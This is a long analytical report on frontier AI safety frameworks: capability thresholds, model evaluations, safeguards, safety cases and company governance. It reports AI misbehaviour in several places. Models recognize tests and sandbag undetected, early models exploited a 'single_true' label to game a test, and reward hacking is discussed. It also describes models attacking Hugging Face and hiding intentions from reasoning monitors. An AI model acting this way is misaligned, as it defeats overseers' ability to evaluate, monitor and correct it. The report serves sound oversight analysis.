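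All of this takes time, and the threshold matters most when time is short. A developer scaling up 9-fold a year passes through a sixfold safety margin in about 10 months, and one scaling up 81-fold a year does so in about 5. Anthropic can act on an expected doubling before observing one, and it concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. Such thresholds would be useful because a company that waits for proof of doubled progress may have little time left to respond.

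Claude Opus 5.5 was released on September 22, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it was far from replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) also evaluated the model on this question. It had access for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own, but METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

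### Two decisions in September 2026

On September 1, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) present the evidence. A public test called ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs, and measures how far it gets toward exploiting each one. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting. But in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published one that it recalled, so some of the score probably reflected memory. OpenAI then built a version of the test with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

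OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the released product's protections. Breaking into the official release took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

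OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but its experts reported on two, so a strict reader could have put Astra just below Critical. Still, a model that can break into both within days would probably find more if left running. Wrongly calling a model Critical mainly leads to delay and extra safeguards, while the opposite mistake could put essential systems at risk. OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical seems right, though it went somewhat beyond what the tests had measured.

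OpenAI treated Astra as High capability in biology and chemistry. It ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared Astra's scores with those of human experts.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
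| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused some questions because OpenAI had trained it to, so the raw scores may understate its knowledge. On the test of hands-on knowledge, adjusting for refusals raises the score by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions, from below the threshold to above it. OpenAI calls the High rating a precaution that laboratory studies might eventually overturn. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of OpenAI's four tests for Critical.

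Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 above the CB-1 threshold and below CB-2, which concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would otherwise have to recruit, rather than only help the team. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

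This is sensible evidence, but it makes the Opus decision only as reliable as the earlier decision. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but was still below CB-2. A model can therefore add a good deal of danger before it crosses the threshold. Anthropic partly accounts for this by giving Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it used for earlier models.

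### How testing fails

Developers run out of usable tests because once models score near the maximum, a test can no longer show whether the next model is slightly or vastly more capable. OpenAI retired two tests that it had used to identify High cyber ability, and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table. It says the thresholds for three of its replacement tests are difficult to set, and it chose them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

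Some tests also measure the wrong thing. In one, a model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one would, from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". In another, OpenAI scored DNA designs against the predictions of an older AI program, so a model could have raised its score by learning that program's mistakes.

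Models may also recognize when they are being tested. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic suppressed that model's internal patterns associated with being tested. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but most other results hardly changed. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its case that misalignment risk is low.

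Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly so that it seems less capable, would be the worst form of this for capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without detection. The researchers had told it to do so, so this is not evidence that it sandbagged in the real tests. But a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying, and OpenAI has shown that its monitors can't always detect when it wasn't.

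More often, the testers themselves fail to bring out what a model can do, which is called under-elicitation. Results depend partly on how many attempts the model gets. In Irregular's tests of long cyberattacks, Astra succeeded on average 59% of the time but solved nine of the ten challenges at least once. The second figure matters more if an attacker can try again. Even a model that succeeds in one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic methods, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound. Underestimating a model can also leave it without safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was why nobody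 was monitoring the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

Deciding whether a model near a threshold has crossed it takes judgment. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its automated-research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This is a good way to handle doubt, because the model gets extra scrutiny even if people disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will settle that question, and instead asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe. It admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

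Experts can consider evidence that test scores don't capture. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cyber evaluations. But the people making these judgments usually work for the company that wants to release the model, so the burden of proof matters a lot. If staff have to show that a model is dangerous before safeguards apply, any doubt favors release. Requiring them to show that it is below the threshold makes doubt favor caution instead.

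### When the thresholds move

A developer can also change the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's definition of CB-2 used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026 the company changed the focus to replacing world-leading specialists, and called this a clarification. Weeks later, it judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but was below CB-2. That judgment would have been harder to defend under the old wording.

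Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds. They wrote the early ones before they knew much about the relevant capabilities, and vague thresholds cause worse disputes than precise ones. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the developer. A company could help them by judging its next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

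Common thresholds would be harder for one company to move. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each of N successive pieces of text the probability pᵢ, then

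perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Developers can use perplexity without guessing which dangerous ability will appear next, and it can keep falling after a model has passed every biology test. But it can't show whether a particular model could help with a weapon, so developers would still need the other tests.

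Perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, since a model with more time to reason can solve harder problems while its perplexity stays the same. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts this limitation and also accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

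## Choosing safeguards and showing that they are enough

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to add safeguards and has many to choose from. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks and sorted nearly all of them into 23 groups. They found that people use the same name for quite different measures. "Red teaming", for example, covers many methods and many dangers, and there is little agreement on who should do it. A developer that promises red teaming therefore commits itself to very little unless it also says who will attack what, and which result would count as a failure.

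### What each safeguard does

*Alignment training* shapes the model to behave as its developers intend. It protects against harm the model would start on its own and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It makes dangerous behavior rarer, while the other safeguards catch or contain it. Alignment training is hard to verify because developers have to judge the result largely from how the model behaves.

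*Isolation* keeps the model in a closed environment, called a sandbox, with only the files, tools and connections it needs. This protects the outside world whatever the model tries to do. OpenAI nests three boundaries, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the company's November policy statement. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. Isolation also makes the model less useful, because it can't work on real systems it has no access to.

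*Limits on access* restrict both what a model can reach and who can use it. OpenAI has reduced standing privileges in its research systems, which limits the damage that one mistake or hostile action can do. It also reserves some of its models' strongest cyber and life-science capabilities for vetted defenders and researchers. Vetting helps most when the same knowledge can be used for both attack and defense, because the wording of a question often doesn't reveal the user's intent.

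*Misuse filters* are classifiers, programs that check requests, answers and actions and block dangerous ones. They protect mainly against people who want the model's help to do harm. Anthropic pays outsiders bug bounties for finding ways past its filters against biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI also uses a filter on its own staff's coding agents, which examines operations that look risky and sends them back to the employee.

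*Monitoring* means watching for dangerous behavior as it happens and alerting people who can step in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-stage system. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

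OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour, which is acceptable for a slow theft of data but not for an attack that takes five minutes. By November OpenAI had added Control Room, a central service that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This helps most when the order also comes quickly, and the monitor can now halt a research task automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet. The software that runs the model has to obtain permission from Control Room to continue, so if the service goes down, frontier research models stop producing output.

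*Weight security* protects the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from thieves who could run it without the other safeguards. For models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over third-party software. For more dangerous models, it recommends roughly level 4 on RAND's security scale, at which even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to succeed. It would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible safety regime, so the necessary level of security depends partly on diplomacy.

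A rival can also copy a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training a second model on the first one's output. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out that the copy may acquire the abilities without the safeguards. Even harmless answers can pass on dangerous abilities, because a model that learns to repair software also learns something about attacking it. OpenAI has concentrated on hiding its models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially valuable as training material. In an internal test, simulated attackers recovered that reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. Rivals can still train on the ordinary answers that customers receive, so hiding the reasoning probably slows copying more than it prevents it.

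### From the laboratory to the public

No developer can use all these safeguards at full strength all the time. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and relies on different safeguards in each.

During *research*, when OpenAI trains and tests a model, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because the model hasn't finished its safety training and the company can't count on alignment to prevent harm. Research can also involve far more activity than ordinary use. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, and a training run can involve huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

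In *internal deployment*, employees use the model for real work. It can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Isolating the model would prevent this work, so OpenAI relies on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Before a model reaches this stage, staff test it for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replay records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. Monitoring then focuses on attempts to move confidential data to unauthorized destinations.

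*External deployment* brings many more users and tasks, and some users want to cause harm. OpenAI still relies on alignment and classifiers, but also investigates incidents afterward. Investigators can compare several accounts and find a pattern that isn't visible in any single conversation. Outside specialists also test the most capable models before release.

Developers used to rely more on isolation during research. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now monitors all internal use of frontier models that involves tools. It also has teams of its strongest models attack its own sandboxes. This response is sensible, but it makes the second stage the most delicate of the three. At that stage, the developer removes the strongest physical barrier before the public has seen the model, and must rely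 instead on evidence about the model's alignment. A developer that postpones its most careful review until public release will conduct it after the model has had access to the systems used to build it and its successors.

### What several layers add up to

OpenAI calls its approach defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one failure does not lead to disaster. As an illustration, if three layers each missed 10% of dangerous actions and their failures were independent, 0.1³, or 0.1%, of those actions would get past all three.

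Now suppose that the layers share a weakness that defeats all of them 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases they work as before, so the share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%.

This is about 51 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness. The table shows the results of four ways to respond.

| Change to the three layers | Share that gets through |
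|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Improve every layer so that it misses 1%, apart from the shared weakness | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses 10% and has the same weakness | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses half of everything but does not have the weakness | 2.5% |
| Remove the shared weakness | 0.1% |

In this example, adding a poor safeguard of a different kind helps more than a tenfold improvement in all the existing ones. Because separate teams build and test the layers, developers tend to notice the quality of each layer more easily than the weaknesses they share. Each layer would miss 14.5% of dangerous actions when tested separately (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1). Someone who assumed that the layers fail independently would multiply the three miss rates and expect 0.3% of dangerous actions to get through, about one-seventeenth of the true figure. To find the shared weakness, testers have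 to attack all the layers together.

Live monitors, alignment tests and investigations of past incidents may share a weakness, because they can all rely on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. If a model learned to leave such intentions out, all three checks would get worse at once. The model and its monitor may also have the same blind spots if they learned from similar data.

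### The structure of a safety case

Listing layers of safeguards doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Other dangerous industries show this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why developing or deploying a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

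A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. The main claim might be that using a certain model inside the company for six months, with stated permissions, adds less than a stated amount to the risk of a catastrophe. The argument breaks this into smaller claims, each supported by evidence, and explains why they add up to the main one. Precision matters most in the main claim. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the risks associated with a model with High capability to be "sufficiently minimized" before the company deploys it. Unless somebody decides beforehand what is sufficient, almost any evidence can support the claim that the company has met this requirement.

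When the danger comes from the model itself, developers usually argue that the model cannot do the harm, that safeguards prevent it, or that the model does not try. Anthropic's recommendations on sabotage use all three arguments. While the risk is barely plausible, a developer can rely heavily on the model's inability to do the harm. As that inability gets harder to show, Anthropic expects developers to add restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

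**The model cannot cause the harm.** The evidence is a set of tests that the model fails even with good tools and many attempts. This is the simplest argument, because a model without the ability is safe whatever its aims and whoever is using it. The argument can fail if the model succeeds even once, if there is evidence that it deliberately underperformed, or if it later gets better tools or wider permissions than it had in the tests. The tests also have to measure the right ability. Anthropic asks whether a model could commit irreversible sabotage, which would generally have to go unnoticed. A model that can damage a program but always leaves obvious traces might pass, so testers have to measure concealment as well as damage.

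**Safeguards prevent it.** Here the developer assumes that the model, or a user, is trying to cause harm, and shows that the attempt would fail. The main evidence is that testers have tried hard to get past the safeguards and failed. The argument breaks down if a route was left untested, if all the layers share a weakness, or if real attackers prove to be better than the testers. Anthropic has a useful standard for its testers' skill: it wants its internal team to become better at finding ways past its filters than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. The argument holds even if alignment training has failed, but the testers have to keep up with the model.

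**The model does not try.** This argument will carry the most weight once models have dangerous abilities and people give them wide access, and it is the hardest to support. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out how Apollo Research will examine it at OpenAI. (Apollo is one of four outside assessors to which OpenAI has promised access, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.) Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

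- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Different evidence would defeat each claim. Training records might show that the model earned rewards by cheating. A tester might get the model to disable a monitor, or an investigator might find a real attempt in the company's logs. The last claim would fail if a model could plan subversion without revealing it in its reasoning, and that would weaken the third claim too. Suppose a model has made three attempts at subversion. If monitors have an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that they miss all three is 0.1%. If they have only a 30% chance of catching each one, it is 34%. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against such attempts at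 the 90% detection rate, but weak evidence at 30%.

A developer that combines the arguments should also check whether one discovery could defeat several of them. For example, if a model has been hiding an ability from its testers, it has that ability and is willing to deceive. The first and third arguments then fail together, and the developer has to rely entirely on prevention.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

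Developers have mostly examined safety before releasing a model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

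The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical safeguards for training. The first aim is to avoid rewarding bad behavior. A model sometimes earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, which is called reward hacking, and training then reinforces that behavior. OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents check the tasks for such flaws, and that automated graders penalize models for exploiting them. The graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors would lose a source of reliable evidence. Developers should also track how often models recognize tests, and set limits beyond which training may not continue.

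To test containment, developers would check that it is safe to do so, then use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach. For monitoring, they would favor a system that misses very little, even if it raises more false alarms. They would also keep records of the agents' activity where nobody can rewrite them. A serious alert would go to a person on call, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged the alert in time.

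IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a proposal under which several senior managers could each veto a training run, and those in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The proposal calls for written dissents that imagine how the run might go wrong. It also recommends that if a model turns out to be misaligned, developers should be able to trace where they have used its output, for instance to create training data or grade other models, and remove its effects.

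The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate case for deployment. Most of it consists of good practices. To turn them into a safety case, the developer would have to state a limit on risk and argue that the practices keep risk below it. Mowshowitz thinks that full adoption would put the industry far ahead of where it was, but would not be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He particularly worries about the habit of enumerating risks.

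Mowshowitz would also count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. This matters for the argument that the model does not try to misbehave, because if a company records only successful attempts, better safeguards will make the model look better aligned even though its behavior hasn't changed.

OpenAI has put part of the idea into practice. By November, it required an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acted as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

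### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which cover its models at the time of publication rather than one planned training run. A Risk Report has to explain how the models' abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the active safeguards fit together, and to assess the overall level of risk. On sabotage, for example, Anthropic commits to describing its systems' abilities and tendencies and how it monitors those systems. Readers can use this material to examine all three arguments about the model.

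A Risk Report must also give Anthropic's reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. This goes further than a safety case, but in one respect it is easier to satisfy. A safety case fails if the risk is above the limit, whereas in a Risk Report Anthropic could conclude that a risk is high and still go ahead because it expects the benefits to be greater. Readers should therefore look for separate answers on how large the risk is and whether it is worth taking, and be wary if optimism about the benefits seems to have affected the risk estimate.

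Anthropic removes some sensitive details from its Risk Reports before publishing them and aims to have credible outsiders review the reports. It publishes its plans for better safeguards separately, in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic will grade its own progress towards the roadmap's goals, but they are not firm commitments. A Risk Report that relies on a planned safeguard is therefore weaker than one that relies on a safeguard already in use.

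### When AI systems help produce the evidence

AI systems already do some of the work behind these arguments. OpenAI uses automated investigators to decide which alarms deserve attention, and expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. Developers have few alternatives, because people can't read everything that thousands of agents write.

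Ordinary error is the more familiar problem. When Saeri and colleagues were compiling their database, they tried using language models to extract safeguards from the documents. The models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures, so people did the extraction. The researchers could check the models' output because they had extracted the same material by hand. Models have improved since, but a developer with millions of logs has no complete human version to compare with.

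It can still check a random sample. Suppose experts review 200 of an AI investigator's decisions and find no mistakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, they can conclude only that its error rate is below about 1.5%, since

(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

In a million decisions, that would allow up to 15,000 mistakes. The developer can learn more about rare but serious errors by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the investigator reports.

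Neither check works well if the AI investigator can recognize the sample and behaves better on it. Anthropic addresses this possibility in its recommendations for models that could automate AI research. By the time such models exist, AI systems might do much of the research behind a safety case, and might be good at deception. Anthropic wants developers to meet very high standards of evidence and to consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

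A safety case becomes circular if a model helps to prove its own alignment. A case based on prevention is also weaker if the model wrote the monitoring software or chose which attacks to test. Tamper-proof records protect evidence once it is collected, but they don't show whether the right evidence was collected. It would help to have an older, less capable model investigate, or one from another developer, because it is less likely to share the model's flaws or cooperate with it. A less capable investigator may also miss more, so developers need a more capable one as well. People should repeat the work themselves for the few results on which the whole case depends. If they can't, the developer should treat those results as unproven and restrict the model accordingly.

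### Response, resilience and recovery

Every safeguard described so far belongs to the developer. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg take a wider view and distinguish three layers that protect humanity. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The risk of extinction is then

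P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, once started) × P(it kills everyone, once global).

Halving any one of the three terms halves the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that investing significantly in all three layers is usually best. A framework that covers only the developer's safeguards affects almost only the first term.

Unlike a developer's safeguards, the outer layers can help wherever the danger comes from. A city that detects a new disease early and stocks protective equipment is safer whether the attacker used a well-guarded model, a stolen one or no AI at all. A hospital that can run for a month without its computer network is safer from cyberattacks, however they are carried out. These measures also help if another developer has weak safeguards or none.

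They are less dependable against an AI system that acts strategically. Unlike a disease, a hostile system might attack a warehouse of medicine before people can use it. The layers can also share weaknesses. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. For example, if a government's emergency planners use the AI system that has just failed, response and resilience could fail along with prevention.

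Recovery is a further layer for catastrophes that people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki say that it need not restore today's institutions or technology, as long as people keep or regain the capacity for a viable human future. This is a more manageable aim for planners than preserving everything. The equation above does not cover the gradual loss of human control, where the equivalent of recovery is the ability to take decisions back.

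Company frameworks contain very little of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* summarizes their measures as information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. Saeri and colleagues drew 23 groups of measures from a wider set of documents, but the closest is still incident response and recovery, which they define as containing harm and restoring safe operations. Anthropic goes a little further for models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons. It promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, draft policy recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers.

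An AI company may be the first to know that a new kind of attack has become possible, months before anyone carries it out. Expecting the company to store food for a continent or run a disease surveillance network would be unreasonable, but it could specify in its framework which public bodies it will warn, how soon, and in how much detail. It could also delay a release until those bodies have had time to prepare.

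## Dividing decisions and oversight inside the company

A safety case needs a reviewer who can reject it. If the manager who wants to launch a model also judges the case and decides what the board hears, the framework doesn't constrain the launch. The team that built the model can propose its release, since it has the evidence. Someone who gains nothing from the launch has to challenge that proposal, and someone has to be able to stop the launch. People who took no part in the decision should later audit how the company reached it. Employees also need a way to report breaches that bypasses whoever committed them.

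### The three lines model

Banks and insurers have long used the three lines model to divide decisions and oversight. Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) applies it to AI developers.

The first line is the researchers and product teams who build and ship the models. They are responsible for the risk, so managing it is part of their daily job. The second line is the risk function, which advises those teams, sets the methods they use and challenges their conclusions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do what they claim. It reports directly to the board, because otherwise nearly everything the board knows would come from the managers it is supposed to oversee.

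For example, engineers build a filter for dangerous biology questions and measure how many attacks it blocks. The risk team checks whether the target for blocked attacks was high enough and whether the testers were as skilled as real attackers. The auditors review past records to see whether anyone lowered the target after a bad result.

Schuett argues that the model can expose gaps, such as a danger that two teams each assumed the other was handling. He considers its benefits plausible but unproven. Banks had risk teams before the 2008 financial crisis, but many of those teams lacked the standing to restrain a profitable trading desk.

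Another difficulty for AI developers is that few people understand the tests, so the researcher best able to judge a test of dangerous ability may be the one who wrote it. A small company can't always avoid this, but it can at least make sure that nobody signs off on their own work.

### Who can block a release

The table compares three developers. Anthropic's entries come from version 3.4 of its policy. OpenAI's come from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which it has since begun to rewrite, and from terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025. Google DeepMind's come from the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework.

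| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils approve the response when a model reaches a threshold |
| Who appoints the overseers | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors; trustees elect their own successors | Company leaders appoint the advisory group; the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company | The framework doesn't say; senior staff lead the councils |
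| What the overseers see | The board and Trust receive each Risk Report, with internal criticism, after the executives approve it | The committee can review decisions and demand information | The councils see the safety case |
| Whether they can block | The board can; the Trust has a veto in one situation | The advisory group can't; the committee can | The councils can, but they are part of management |

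Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant launches, receives reports of breaches and interprets the policy. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post. A co-founder can refuse a chief executive more easily than a hired compliance manager could, but Kaplan is also responsible for the research he may have to restrain. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

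The Trust's veto applies when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report. This case deserves the extra check because a company can easily use such comparisons to excuse a release. But the officer who interprets the policy presumably decides whether the argument played a "major role". Risk Reports also appear every three to six months rather than with each model, so a model could reach the public before either body votes.

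In other cases the Trust has to act through the board. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* explains. If the Trust objected to a launch planned for the following week, it would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. Threatening to replace directors might work faster than replacing them. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

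Anthropic (2026) emphasizes that the trustees hold no equity in the company, but other interests, such as a future job there, could also compromise their independence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that one trustee left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests he had been lenient with the company, but a rule barring trustees from joining it for a few years after they leave the Trust would remove that doubt. The four remaining trustees come from global health, national security policy, central banking and astrophysics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and says that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

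Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. The chief executive could break a tie among the other six directors, so the vacancy gave more power to the person the Trust is supposed to check. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that, after the listing, the Trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI* (2026). If the secondhand account of the seventh seat is right, the Trust can appoint and remove only three of the seven directors on its own.

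OpenAI's strongest check is its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. The chief executive can decide without waiting for the lower-level Safety Advisory Group, whose members serve one-year terms. Under the Delaware terms, the committee's chair may attend the operating company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. The terms also require that company's directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security matters. Anthropic's directors have to balance such interests against others, so OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper. It still depends on part-time committee members hearing about a problem before the launch.

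Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and its framework gives nobody outside management a vote. The company's councils may be expert and stubborn, but the public would have no obvious way of finding out if senior executives overrode them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The change reportedly came at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and added that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, divided by subject, and apparently nobody lost a job.

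An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin's outlet added the denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two sides agree that OpenAI divided responsibility by subject. They disagree about whether a single team still exists, but that matters less than what Jain has the staff and mandate to do. Specialists who work closely with the engineers may spot problems sooner, but someone still has to judge the combined risk. If the people who make that judgment also build the safeguards, then whatever the team is called, OpenAI has merged its first two lines of defense.

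### Safety culture and protected reporting

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying because they feared that rubber seals would fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. One of the engineers later testified that they had been asked to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove it safe.

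Hendrycks and colleagues use the Challenger disaster to argue that expertise and good intentions don't prevent accidents, since NASA had both. They want developers to build a safety culture, in which staff regard safety as their own responsibility and keep questioning whether things are as safe as they look. They also recommend a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. Challenger suggests that a company needs formal oversight roles as well as a safety culture, because the engineers warned the right people in time, but nobody who agreed with them had the power to stop the launch.

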